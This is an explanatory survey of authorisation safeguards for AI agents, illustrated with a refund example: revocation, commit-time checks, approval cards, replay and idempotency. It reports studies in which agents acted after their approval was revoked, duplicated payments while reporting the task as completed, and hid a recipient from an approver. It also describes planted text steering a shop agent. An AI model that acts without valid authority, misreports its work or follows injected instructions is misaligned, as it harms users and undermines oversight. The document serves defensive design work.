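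When several delegations are withdrawn at once, a system must calculate their effects together. If Dana and Omar both lose their rights and the system checks each withdrawal separately, each check finds that the payments agent still has the other manager's support. The agent then keeps working with no support. In random graphs, combining the results of separate checks missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority in about 21% of the sampled sets of withdrawals.

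To make these decisions, the system has to store where each permission came from, not just what the agent may do now. *ResidualAuth* (2026) proves that two histories can produce the same current permissions but require opposite answers after the same revocation. For example, an agent authorised only by Dana and one authorised by both managers may have the same rights before Dana's move, but only the second should keep them afterwards.

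VERA determines which agents keep their authority, but the refunds they have already started may still be running on Dana's. For those, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* records every minimal set of roots that would be sufficient for a task, and which set the task is actually using. There are two basic cases:

- **Either manager is enough.** The sufficient sets are {Dana} and {Omar}. A refund that uses {Dana} can switch to {Omar}.
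- **Both managers must agree.** The only sufficient set is {Dana, Omar}. Once Dana's authority ends, Omar's alone is insufficient, so the refund has to stop.

Even in the first case, the system must make a fresh decision under Omar's current authority and replace Dana's in a single step. The refund must stay exactly as it was, with the same order and no larger effect, and the system issues a receipt that nobody can use for another task. Any further work the refund has started needs its own switch or must be part of the same one. Without these conditions, someone could keep using a withdrawn permission by changing the name on it.

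The company still has to decide when Omar's general authority justifies continuing a particular refund. If it withdrew Dana's rights because of suspected fraud, Omar should probably review her pending refunds before the system switches them to him.

### Which step stopped the late effect

The protocol's test used a separate worker process that acknowledges a cancellation and then tries to complete an effect. In each comparison, the worker had already scheduled the effect before anyone intervened.

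| Intervention | Late attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Both accepted |
| New epoch, no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| New epoch and barrier | 2 | Both refused |
| New epoch and barrier, then a restart | 1 | Refused |
| New epoch and barrier, with a process that had opened the records earlier | 1 | Refused |

The scheduled effect was the same in the first three rows, so comparing them shows that the barrier stopped it. Advancing the epoch only prevented new permissions.

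These were among 17 test cases, all of which ended as the researchers had specified in advance. In others, the system refused to report quiescence when a barrier was missing, and rejected an action that needed two roots but presented only one. The researchers also altered the recorded histories in 44 ways and recalculated their hashes so that the files looked intact. A separately written checker rejected all 44 because the events were no longer consistent with each other.

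The sample is tiny, and the same researchers chose the cases and the expected answers. All the effects were harmless entries in a local file, and the tests used no real payment service, MCP server or A2A agent. The tests support the claim that the code follows the protocol. Whether the protocol works across many services depends on proofs, whose assumptions each real service would have to meet.

Santos-Grueiro's work on Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages, gives some evidence that a real service can support a barrier. It adds a gate that records the epoch of each write request when Kafka authorises it. When someone revokes the permission, the gate refuses new requests under that epoch and waits for earlier ones to finish before it reports success. Unauthorised late writes fell from ten in ten trials to none, and required work still finished. In one comparison, the full design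 reduced throughput by 15% to 19%, though the measurements varied widely. The work covered one kind of write on a fixed set of servers.

### Where the protocol cannot give an answer

If the payment provider offers no way to list pending refunds, install a barrier or confirm a final result, the protocol has to answer "indeterminate". The proof compares a provider that has nothing left to do with one that still has a delayed refund under Dana's authority. If the company receives the same information in both situations, any rule that answers "quiescent" will be wrong when the refund is still pending. A rule that never answers "quiescent" avoids this error but can't confirm that the provider has finished when it has. The company could install the barrier in its own gateway in front of the provider, which would stop new requests but not the ones already sent.

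If a provider remains unreachable, the company likewise may never get a final answer, and must decide whether to isolate the provider or accept the uncertainty.

Paths missing from the company's list are more dangerous, because they can produce a false "quiescent". If an employee set up a webhook and nobody registered it, the verifier will not check for its report. Santos-Grueiro's first analysis of Kafka made a similar omission. It treated a revocation as complete once every server had applied it, ignoring requests that had passed the permission check but not yet reached the log. A paused request then wrote its data after the revocation had been deemed complete. Formal proofs did not prevent this error, because a proof covers only the paths it includes.

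The protocol also cannot reverse a refund that the payment service accepted before its barrier. The receipt shows that the refund happened under Dana's old authority and that this authority can have no further effects. Recovering the $400 would require a new transaction, requested by someone with current authority.

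## Does an earlier approval still cover the action about to run?

Suppose Dana still works in finance and keeps her refund rights. At 10:00, the assistant proposes a $400 refund on order 4127, which lists two broken lamps at $200 each. Dana approves it, and the call waits in a queue. At 10:05, a warehouse worker edits the order because one of the lamps turned out to be intact. At 10:06, the host sends the call and the payment service pays $400.

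Dana's grant is still live, her token is valid, and she approved this exact refund. But she approved it because two lamps were broken, and the order no longer shows that.

Running an action on an outdated approval is a time-of-check to time-of-use failure, in which a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the old answer. The gap may last microseconds in an operating system, but an agent's call may wait hours for a person or another service. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a case in a coding agent where one session queues a change to a file for approval, and a second session gets its own change approved and saves it. When the queued change runs, it overwrites the newer version because nothing compares the file with the version the approver had in mind.

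A different failure looks much the same to the customer. Suppose nobody edits the order, but the call that runs sends the $400 to a card Dana never saw. Her approval never covered that refund, so checking for changes since ten o'clock would not catch the error.

### Approvals that missed the action

Both failures have occurred in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about OpenClaw and two coding agents, Cursor and Claude Code. In each case, the product acted outside the scope of an approval, and the vendor has since fixed the flaw. The five examples below show how the cases vary.

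| Product | What the user or operator approved | What ran | Change in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A command to run a script | The same command, after the script had been rewritten | Yes |
| OpenClaw | An action that then waited in a queue | The action, after the policy had become stricter | Yes |
| Cursor | A command shown on screen | The command with hidden arguments | No |
| OpenClaw | A file transfer | The transfer on another machine | No |
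| Claude Code | A plugin at a fixed version | The latest version from a branch of the same name | No |

Twelve of the 17 were mismatches of the kind in the last three rows. In the other five, an approval was still accepted after something had changed. A gate that checks only for changes would have missed most of the 17. The advisories can't show how common either failure is, because 13 of them concern OpenClaw and Santos-Grueiro chose them because they fit the problem.

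A script rewritten after approval is a difficult case because the text of the command stays the same. PORTICO's handles tie a permission to a particular file and kind of operation, but a rewritten script is still the same file. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that stores each argument either by value or as a reference to one specific version, and refuses the call if it can do neither.

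### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorisation. It applies at the commit point, the last moment at which the payment service can still withhold the refund. At that moment, at least one justification must have all five of these parts:

| Part | For Dana's refund |
|---|---|
| A live grant | Dana's approval names this refund, and nobody has withdrawn it |
| Current facts | The order is still at the version she approved |
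| Completed dependencies | The warehouse has confirmed the damage, if the policy requires that |
| An exact match | The order, amount, recipient and operation are the ones she approved |
| A permitted path | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the task that produced the call |

A policy may leave out the facts, dependencies or path for some actions, but never the grant or the match.

The evidence comes from different places. The approval service can attest to Dana's decision, the order database to the version, and the host to the state of the task. Each signs its claim and writes in the identifier of the justification it belongs to. If J is a justification, the rule is

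there is a J such that, for every required part, J supplies a valid claim.

An easier rule to program is

for every required part, there is a J that supplies a valid claim.

The easier rule lets the gate take the grant from one justification and the facts from another.

A refund goes through these steps:

1. The assistant proposes the refund and lists the justifications that might cover it. It can pass on their identifiers but can't write or alter the claims.
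2. Trusted software collects the claims directly from the services that own the facts.
3. CommitGate, the monitor that Santos-Grueiro built, checks the signatures and current values and selects one complete justification.
4. The payment service repeats the check in the same database transaction that records the refund, so nothing can change between the check and the write.

If Dana withdraws her approval but Omar has separately approved the same refund on the current order, the refund can go ahead on Omar's approval.

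Step 4 provides the protection. In tests on three small services, a final check of the resource before the write still let through nine of 12 unauthorised actions, including every one where authority ended just after the check. Services that checked and wrote in one step let through none, with or without CommitGate in front of them. CommitGate mainly removes the need for each service to have its own selection logic, and it can report which piece of evidence is missing.

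### Two approvals that add up to nothing

Santos-Grueiro's main example shows what goes wrong under the easier rule. An agent wants to change the status of ticket 42.

1. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7.
2. The ticket changes and is now at version 8.
3. Someone gives approval 4, for version 8.
4. Someone revokes approval 4. Approval 3 is still live.

| | Is the approval live? | Does it refer to the current version? |
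|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, revoked | Yes, version 8 |
| Approval 3's grant with approval 4's version | Yes | Yes |

A gate that checks each column separately accepts the combination in the last row, because both claims are genuine and current. Yet no live approval covers the current ticket. Whoever gave approval 3 had seen an older version, and the person who approved the current version later withdrew that approval. Commit-time authorisation rejects the combination because the two claims carry different identifiers.

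Santos-Grueiro gives a computer-checked proof that every justification the rule accepts includes a live grant issued at the current version. The proof assumes that the policy requires a version claim, the services sign honestly, and no two justifications share an identifier. If a service reuses an identifier, a mixed justification can pass.

None of the 17 advisories involved such a combination. It appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, including one in which the gate let the write through when its identifier check was switched off. A developer who adds an approval check and a version check at different times could plausibly make this mistake, but there is no evidence yet of how often it happens.

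### Whether the agent notices

A well-instructed agent might recheck the order itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks, telling them in the prompt that a change was allowed only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the facts behind it changed. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many runs finished the task through an unauthorised action.

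| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests. A notice was almost enough for the three strongest models. The status tool helped GPT much more than Sonnet. GPT used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet used it in 12.

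The column without a signal makes the agents look worse than they were, because in some runs the agent could not have discovered that the approval was gone, and any completed task counted against it. But the agents also missed changes that their ordinary reading tools would have shown. Of 14 such changes, GPT acted wrongly on eight and Gemma on 13.

Measuring only task completion would miss these errors. In three retail tasks from τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents, someone revoked the approval just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models still made the change in every attempt, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

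Even an agent that always rechecks an approval can act without a valid one, because the approval may lapse after the last check. LangChain's optional approval step makes this unavoidable because it shows the reviewer a pending call, waits for the answer, and then runs the call without consulting the model again. When Santos-Grueiro changed the approval or the ticket during that wait, LangChain carried out all 28 writes across 23 runs without valid authority. With a commit-time check added, the software refused all 28 in matching runs. The four hosted models then reread the ticket in all 20 of their runs and made 19 authorised writes.

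The agent's own actions can also make an approval outdated. All five models put two changes to one ticket into a single message, and both changes were approved while the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer matched its approval, but LangChain still ran it each time.

With the check in place, no unauthorised writes occurred, which is unsurprising because the check and the scoring used the same rule. The more informative result is that agents could often carry on after a refusal. In a coding test, the three strongest models tried to publish finished work after someone had silently revoked permission for the live site. In 11 of 12 runs, they published to a separately approved test site, which their instructions named as the fallback.

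CommitGate's extra structure added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the typical admission time, compared with a simpler program that checked the same evidence. That figure excludes the time needed for the checks themselves. The whole sequence of checking, reserving and writing took about 47 to 57 milliseconds.

### When the approval and the order have different owners

The payment service can lock its own records while it pays, but Dana's approval may be stored in a separate company service. Dana could therefore withdraw the approval after the payment service checks it but before it pays.

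Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact action:

1. The approval service checks the complete justification and issues a reservation. It names the refund, the order version and an expiry time, and has a one-time identifier.
2. The payment service confirms that the reservation matches the refund, that the order is still at that version, and that the reservation is unexpired and unused.
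3. In the same transaction, it marks the reservation as used and records the refund.

In 300 test requests where the service owned the ticket but not the approval, checking only the ticket's version never caught a withdrawn approval. Asking both services shortly before the write caught approvals withdrawn before the services answered but missed later withdrawals, while reservations protected against both.

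The price is another staleness window. If Dana withdraws her approval a second after the approval service issues the reservation, the payment service can still use it until it expires. With a lifetime of τ and clocks that are each within ε of the true time, this can continue for at most

τ + 2ε.

A shorter lifetime narrows the window but leaves slow clients with expired reservations. When 16 workers shared one program, the typical delay before using a reservation was 342 milliseconds, so almost no requests finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime. When each worker had its own program, over 95% of requests for different records finished within the limit.

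A longer lifetime does not help when many workers want to change the same record. In each burst of 16 requests, one succeeded and moved the record to a new version, so the other 15 failed because they were still tied to the old one. This would rarely matter for Dana's team, but a stock count that changes every second would need a different kind of check.

### When the tool itself changes

The program that interprets a call can change while the order, the approval and the call itself stay the same. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* found this in GitHub's official MCP server, which lets agents create code repositories. If a call gives only a name, version 1.4 creates a private repository and version 1.3 a public one. Suppose an agent proposes "create project-x" under version 1.4, and the operator goes back to version 1.3 while the call waits for approval. The approved call then creates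 a public repository. A similar change in Microsoft's server for its Azure cloud determined whether a new resource was reachable from the public internet.

Comparing tool descriptions wouldn't always catch this. Two versions of another server, for Git, had the same relevant description, but one rejected a dangerous argument and the other acted on it. Announcing the update doesn't help either if the host keeps calls made before it. The researchers updated a test tool while calls from a hosted model waited for permission, and all 12 calls had the new effect.

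A host can prevent this by recording which version of the tool the model saw and sending the call only to that version. This is safe but strands every waiting call when the operator removes the old version. The researchers propose a narrower exception. When the model makes the call, the host may also record one replacement version, provided that

actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ approved effects.

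The prediction comes from a reviewed description of the tool's code. The host then checks the prediction for this call, and uses the replacement only after the old version has finished all its work.

The researchers compared four policies for calls made under version 1.4 when only version 1.3 remained. Three calls specified a private repository, and three omitted the setting.

| Policy | Explicitly private | Setting left out |
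|---|---|---|
| Only the original version | None ran | None ran |
| Refuse the whole new release | None ran | None ran |
| Accept the whole new release | All three ran | All three became public |
| Check each call | All three ran | None ran |

The method depends on people describing each tool correctly. Descriptions for four tools covered 29 of 32 official releases without edits, and the other three went to a person for review. The check added under half a millisecond on one machine, but about ten milliseconds in a distributed set-up, where throughput also fell to 63% of normal under heavy load.

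A company could get part of the benefit with little work by having the host fill in important settings before it asks for approval. If the refund tool might change its default from the original card to store credit, the call should state the destination. This doesn't help when a new version of the tool treats an explicit value differently.

### What the approver saw

Dana can only approve what she understands from the screen. If the agent writes the description, it can describe one refund and request another. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent adds a hidden copy to an outsider and leaves the copy out of its description. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved this request when they saw the agent's description, and all refused it when they saw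 a card that listed both recipients.

The card came from a gateway that the agent can't alter. For Dana's refund, it would work as follows:

1. The gateway converts the proposed call into a standard form, with every argument included, and computes its hash.
2. It builds the approval card from that form. Hidden characters become visible, and any text from the agent goes in a box marked as untrusted.
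3. Dana approves on her phone, which uses a passkey, a private key stored on the device, to sign a value that includes the hash.
4. The gateway runs the call it stored in step 1. If the agent submits different arguments, the gateway refuses.

European payment rules already require something similar when a person pays online. The code that confirms the payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and the payer must see both.

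Across 23 test attacks of eight kinds, the model approvers caught 30% when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the card, but none when shown the description. In most of those refusals, the approvers objected to placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real messages. Without those cases, the refusal rate would be about 2%. These figures apply to the AI approvers that some products now use, as Kodathala and colleagues did not test people.

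The agent's own text is risky even in a marked box. When a simulated approver believed that text, 54% of attacks with a false description succeeded, the same rate as with no trusted card. Removing the box cut the rate to 5%. The language models, however, did equally well with or without the box.

Using a separate phone made no measurable difference, but the attacker in the tests could not control the computer's display. The phone is more useful when the computer may be compromised or when the company later has to prove to an outsider that Dana's device signed the approval.

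Many frameworks do not tie an approval to the call it was given for. Of the eight approval mechanisms the researchers could test for this link, three kept it, one kept it partly and four did not. In LangGraph, anyone able to resume a paused run could change the arguments and send a bare "approve". In a test of the form that MCP servers use to ask the user a question, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both ran after the user accepted.

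A good card records exactly what Dana approved, but the order can still change after she signs. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by tying a customer's confirmation to the exact proposal and the state of the records at that moment. In its example, planted text tells a shop's agent to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card and adds that the customer has agreed. The gate blocks the call because it has no confirmation from the customer and the gift card isn't on the account. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms on a trusted screen, and the corrected call goes through. Missing confirmations seem to be common with small models. Of 1,702 calls the gate stopped in customer-service tests, 338 were changes the customer had not confirmed.

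### Choosing which facts to check

All of this depends on someone listing the facts an approval relies on. If the refund policy checks only how many lamps were broken, it will miss a fraud warning on the customer's account. Santos-Grueiro excludes omitted facts from the guarantee.

A broader check reduces this danger but causes needless refusals, because even correcting a typo in the order's notes moves the order to a new version. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using 16 kinds of operation on a real database. They made either a harmful or a harmless change while an action was pending.

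| What the check compares | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|---|
| A counter for any change in the system | None | 100% |
| The version of the record | None | 80% |
| The facts listed in the policy | None | None |

The 80% reflects the choice of test cases, since four in five of the harmless changes touched the record itself. More importantly, the check on listed facts missed all five further hazards that the policy didn't mention. A version check would catch a change to an omitted fact stored in the same record, but not to one in another table or service.

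A company could reasonably use the version check for large refunds, where a mistake would be much worse than a second review, and the listed facts for small ones. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) proposes measuring both the invalid and the valid actions that a gate lets through, since a gate could block every invalid action by refusing everything.

The gate itself also has to record which version the model read. When Zheng and colleagues let the model supply the version number, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. In 44% of its proposals, one small model gave a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the changed record's new version.

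### Services that cannot check and write together

An outside payment provider may offer no way to make a refund depend on Dana's approval. This is a serious limit, because the approval could change after the company's own gateway checks it, while the request is still travelling. In the database tests, the researchers timed every change to fall between the check and the write. A program that checked first and wrote separately then made unsafe writes in 45.5% of cases, the same rate as one that never checked. Real changes would rarely fall in that gap, so a late check is still worth having.

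Some providers accept conditional requests, which take effect only if a record is still at a stated version. These guard against changes to the provider's record but not against withdrawal of the approval, which the company holds. The company could stop accepting withdrawals for the few seconds a request is in transit, so that everyone knows when the approval became final. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design that rechecks permits just before an action, reports that its test version achieved one-step checking only in memory. Each real provider would need its own transaction method or a way to compensate for an action that should not have happened. The company should be more willing to delay emails than refunds, because a payment can often be returned but an email can't be unsent.

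### Asking people again

If every edit to an order sends the refund back to Dana for approval, she may stop reading the requests. In the user study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. Both studies suggest that more prompts do not mean more scrutiny, though the first sample is small and the second includes only cases that ended badly.

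An attacker can exploit this by sending requests until someone gives in. Kodathala and colleagues limited the number of pending requests and locked out an agent after three refusals. Their simulated approver still let the attack through 45% to 60% of the time.

Commit-time checks need not cause more prompts, because software can repeat the check without asking anyone. Dana has to decide again only if a fact she relied on has changed, and the host can then show her the difference, such as the number of broken lamps falling from two to one. The host can also prompt less often when it can contain any damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running commands in a restricted environment cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

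For routine work, Dana could give a standing approval with limits, such as refunds of up to $50 for items the warehouse has marked as broken. Santos-Grueiro's rule allows this if the approval service checks each refund against the recorded limits and issues a separate claim for it. The software tested in *Options, Not Clicks* attached a boundary to every "Always Allow", whereas the ordinary version gave unlimited use of the tool. Standing approvals do make a careless click riskier. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulation, when the approver often clicked without reading, attacks that reused an approval for a new recipient succeeded 70% of the time if standing approvals were offered and 30% if they were not.

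## How is one approval kept from being used twice?

Dana approves a $500 refund and the payment service pays it. A minute later, an identical call arrives. Dana still has her refund rights, the call matches her approval, and nobody has edited the order, so a check for changes that would invalidate the approval finds none and lets the call through. To refuse the second call, the gate or the payment service needs a record that the approval has already been used for a refund.

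### Timestamps, nonces and challenges

The classical defences assume an attacker who copies a message on a network and sends it again, possibly without being able to read it. MIT's *replay cache*, a documentation page for the login system Kerberos, describes an attacker who resends an encrypted command to delete the first message in a mailbox. The original command has already deleted one message, so the replay deletes the message that is now first.

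| Defence | How the receiver spots a copy | What the defence needs |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The time in the message is too old | Clocks that roughly agree |
| Nonce | The one-time value is already on record | A lasting record of the values used |
| Challenge | The reply doesn't contain the random number the receiver has just sent | An extra exchange of messages |

Timestamps became a standard answer after Denning and Sacco found a flaw in a protocol that Needham and Schroeder had published in 1978. The protocol lets two parties, A and B, get a shared key from a server they both trust. Clark (1996), in *Attacking Authentication Protocols*, sets out its five messages:

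1. A asks the server for a key to use with B and includes a nonce.
2. The server sends A the new key, A's nonce and a sealed package for B. The package contains the key and A's name, and only B can open it.
3. A forwards the package to B.
4. B encrypts a nonce of its own with the new key and sends it to A as a challenge.
5. A decrypts the nonce, subtracts one, and returns the result encrypted with the same key.

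A's nonce lets A confirm that the server's reply is new, but B's package contains nothing that shows when the server made it. Suppose an attacker recorded an old package and has since obtained the key inside it. The attacker can send the package to B and answer B's challenge with the old key, because the challenge checks only that the other party has the key, not that the key is new.

In *Timestamps in key distribution protocols* (1981), Denning and Sacco proposed adding the time to the package so that B can refuse an old package. They pointed out that this also makes the last two messages unnecessary. According to Clark, the original designers preferred to add a handshake at the start.

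A timestamp limits how old a message can be, but not how many times it can be used. The Security Protocols Open Repository's *Denning-Sacco shared key* describes an attack, published by Lowe in 1997, in which an attacker resends A's timestamped package to B. B concludes that A wants another session and accepts it.

Kerberos, which grew out of the repaired protocol, combines timestamps with a record of those already received. It allows clocks to differ by up to five minutes, so a server could accept a copied message for that long. *Kerberos With Clocks Adrift* (Davis, Geer and Ts'o, 1996) explains that each server therefore stores every timestamp it receives for five minutes and refuses repeats. The timestamps also keep the record small. Without them, a server could never safely forget a message, and *Replay Prevention in Authentication Systems* notes that its record would grow without limit.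 aiAuthZ's 300-second window and stored nonces follow the same pattern, as does DPoP's signed statement.

The combination still has gaps. A computer restarting after a power failure may have the wrong time, so an attacker could replay the previous day's traffic to it. Davis and colleagues propose that the computer use a challenge once, when it joins the network, and timestamps after that. MIT's page describes another gap, in which an attacker blocks a message to one service and uses it once at another service on the same machine.

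### A new token for an old approval

All these defences look for a copy of an earlier message, but an agent can repeat an action by writing a new one. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, describe how this defeats single-use tokens. With Dana's refund, it would happen like this:

1. Dana confirms one $500 refund, and the issuer creates a single-use token, z₁.
2. The payment service accepts z₁, pays $500 and marks z₁ as used.
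3. The network loses the service's reply.
4. The assistant can't tell whether the refund went through, so it requests the refund again.
5. The issuer still has Dana's confirmation on file. It creates a new single-use token, z₂.
6. The payment service has no record of z₂ and pays another $500.

Each token worked only once, and the second request had its own timestamp and nonce, but the assistant reused Dana's approval. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay, which can happen without an attacker. They define it as using an authorisation more often than its budget allows, even if every token is new.

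The researchers tested three model families on 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of uncertain outcome. They ran each combination with three random seeds, for 10,152 runs in total. Agents proposed an equivalent call again in 4,036 runs, or 39.8%.

| What happened to the first call | Runs with an equivalent second call |
|---|---|
| The reply was lost | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
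| The agent delegated the work or restarted | 24% |

Every run included an uncertain outcome, so these rates don't measure how often agents repeat calls in ordinary use. A repeated proposal doesn't always produce a repeated effect. An issuer that tracked only token identifiers refused every reuse of z₁ but issued a new token for all 4,036 repeated requests.

### One record for one approval

Xu and colleagues propose CapLease, which counts uses of the approval instead of uses of a token. It runs after another gate has decided that the action is permitted, and identifies an authorisation by three things:

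α = (σ, e, b).

Here σ is the action, made up of the user, the operation, all its arguments and the resource it affects. The confirmation event e identifies the specific approval Dana gave, and the budget b is the number of times she allowed the action to run, normally one. The agent, the session and the task are stored separately and limit where the authorisation can be used. Handing the refund to the payments agent therefore doesn't create a second authorisation.

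For Dana's refund, CapLease works as follows:

1. **Issued.** The ledger, a lasting database, creates a record for this action and this confirmation. It allows only one record for each such pair, so a second request returns the existing record.
2. **Prepared.** Just before the call, the ledger moves the record from "issued" to "prepared" in a single step. If several agents try at once, only one succeeds. The ledger also derives an idempotency key, an identifier that tells the payment service which requests are repeats of the same operation.
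3. **The call.** The payments agent sends the refund with the key. The payment service pays and returns a receipt containing the same key.
4. **Committed.** The ledger checks the receipt and marks the record as committed.

If the reply is lost, the record stays at "prepared". The software then sends the same call with the same key, and the payment service returns the result of the first refund without paying again.

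The ledger needs a "prepared" state, meaning that the refund may have happened, because the ledger and the payment service usually can't update their records in one transaction. If the ledger recorded the use only after the payment, a crash in between would leave the refund paid and the approval still marked unused. If it marked the refund complete before the payment, a crash could leave the customer unpaid and the refund still marked complete.

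For an approval with a larger budget, the record has several slots, each with its own key:

k = H(ν, j, tool),

where H is a hash function, ν is the record's number and j is the slot's. Dana could approve three identical $20 vouchers, for example, and each would have a different key. If she withdraws her approval before a slot reaches "prepared", the ledger refuses the call. After that, recovery continues with the existing key.

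### The tests, and an ordinary ledger

Xu and colleagues tested recovery with 12,000 schedules that killed and restarted the software at twelve different points. When the receiving service honoured the key, CapLease never revived a used approval, allowed a call beyond the budget or caused a duplicate effect. Every prepared or committed operation could still recover, so these results did not come from refusing every call. CapLease also stayed within budgets of one, two, five and ten uses across 7,896 tests. The ledger steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

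CapLease was compared with earlier systems on 282 workflows. Three systems that check whether an action is authorised stopped most improper first actions but allowed every repeat. Another system issued single-use grants, each for one exact operation. It rejected reused grants but issued a new one for the same confirmation.

CapLease sends the agent a signed description of the authorisation. The researchers also built a second version, Server Ledger, which uses the same database records and steps but gives the agent only a reference to the record on the server. It prevented every failure that CapLease prevented. The protection therefore comes from the lasting record and the single-step updates, so a company that runs its own gate can get it from an ordinary database without adopting a new token format. The signed description may still help when separate programs need to read an approval's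 limits without contacting the server.

The same team built both versions and chose which failures to test. A database that forbids a second record will refuse one, so the comparison between the versions is more informative than the absence of failures. CapLease also depends on people describing the tools correctly. When a description wrongly marked a tool with side effects as read-only, the system allowed 97.1% of 9,584 unsafe test cases.

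### Why the payment service must honour the key

The ledger doesn't show whether a refund marked "prepared" went through. If the payment service ignores idempotency keys, retrying the call may pay the customer twice, and not retrying may leave the customer unpaid. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with a service that ignored keys. The ledger still limited the calls it admitted, but a crash after the effect but before the receipt led to duplicates.

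Looking up whether the refund exists seems an obvious way out. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that it can't always work for a service without keys:

1. A refund request times out. It may have failed completely, or it may still be travelling and take effect after a delay δ.
2. Until it takes effect and becomes visible, every lookup gives the same answer in both cases, which is that no refund exists.
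3. If the request failed, the assistant can complete the task only by sending it again. Suppose it always does so within a time T.
4. Let λ be the time a new refund takes to appear in lookups. If δ is longer than T + λ, the assistant has the same information in both cases when it decides, so it also sends the refund again when the first request is still travelling.
5. Both requests arrive, and the customer gets $1,000.

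The assistant could wait until the first request must have arrived or failed, but to do this it needs to know the longest possible delay, which few services publish.

Li measured the problem in 25,930 runs on simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets. The six strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs when only the reply was lost, because they checked before retrying. They duplicated it in 56% of runs when the first request was still in transit, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice. In the last case the agent sees no error, so it has no reason to check. Across the models in Li's main analysis, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with duplicates.

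Li's 0.5% is far lower than the 58% that Xu and colleagues found after a lost reply, but Xu and colleagues counted repeated proposals, while Li counted repeated effects in a setting where agents could usually look up what had happened. Li's tasks also ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the failures that a lookup can resolve.

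Idempotency keys helped much more than waiting. When Li added key support to every action that needed it, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In tests with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited up to an hour before checking got exactly one effect in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When all of those actions supported keys and the software attached them, it got exactly one effect in 94% of runs, and the average run took a minute and a half.

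An agent can also cause duplicates by trusting a lookup too much. When a service offered no way to check, the strongest models usually asked a person, and duplicates were less common (13%) than when a lookup existed (28% to 31%). Some client software also resends failed requests without telling the model. In Li's tests, this reduced the share of runs in which the action took effect exactly once from 72% to 50%.

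Li also notes that Model Context Protocol's label for tools that are safe to repeat is only a hint, like its other labels. A host should test how the service handles a repeated key before relying on that behavior for refunds.

### Who should hold the key

A retry must use the same key as the first attempt. In Li's tests, agents retried a delayed request with the original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. In 56 other retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those retries caused duplicates. In two more, the agent made up a new key, and both retries caused duplicates.

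*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) shows how easily a model can confuse keys. It defines a retry as justified only if the evidence shows that the first attempt has ended without an effect and can't have one later, or if the service guarantees that the original key will prevent a second effect. In the test, a call had timed out, the service gave that guarantee, and the prompt stated the original key. Some prompts also mentioned a useless key.

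When the prompt called the useless key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the right key in 10 of 40 decisions, used the wrong one in 11, and left the task unresolved in the other 19. When the prompt called the useless key an "Alternative key string", Luna chose correctly 39 times. Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly all 40 times under either description.

The test covered four invented programming tasks with the models' reasoning switched off, so Luna might do better in ordinary use. Either way, a host doesn't need to leave this choice to the model. It can store one key with each approved action and attach that key itself, replacing any key the model supplies.

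### When the outcome stays unknown

An assistant can avoid refunding Dana's customer twice and still be unable to tell Dana whether the first refund went through. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), a study unconnected with CapLease, tested for these two problems separately by crashing an agent's software or making it repeat requests. Three simpler designs repeated the effect in 117 of 200 cases, and the full design never did. Without the step that checks with the receiving service after a crash, the design still caused no duplicates, but it couldn't determine the outcome in any of 100 crashes that followed an effect.

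The full design processed about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as finished if it couldn't save evidence, which left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when the researcher made saving fail. A company might accept both drawbacks for refunds but not for order lookups.

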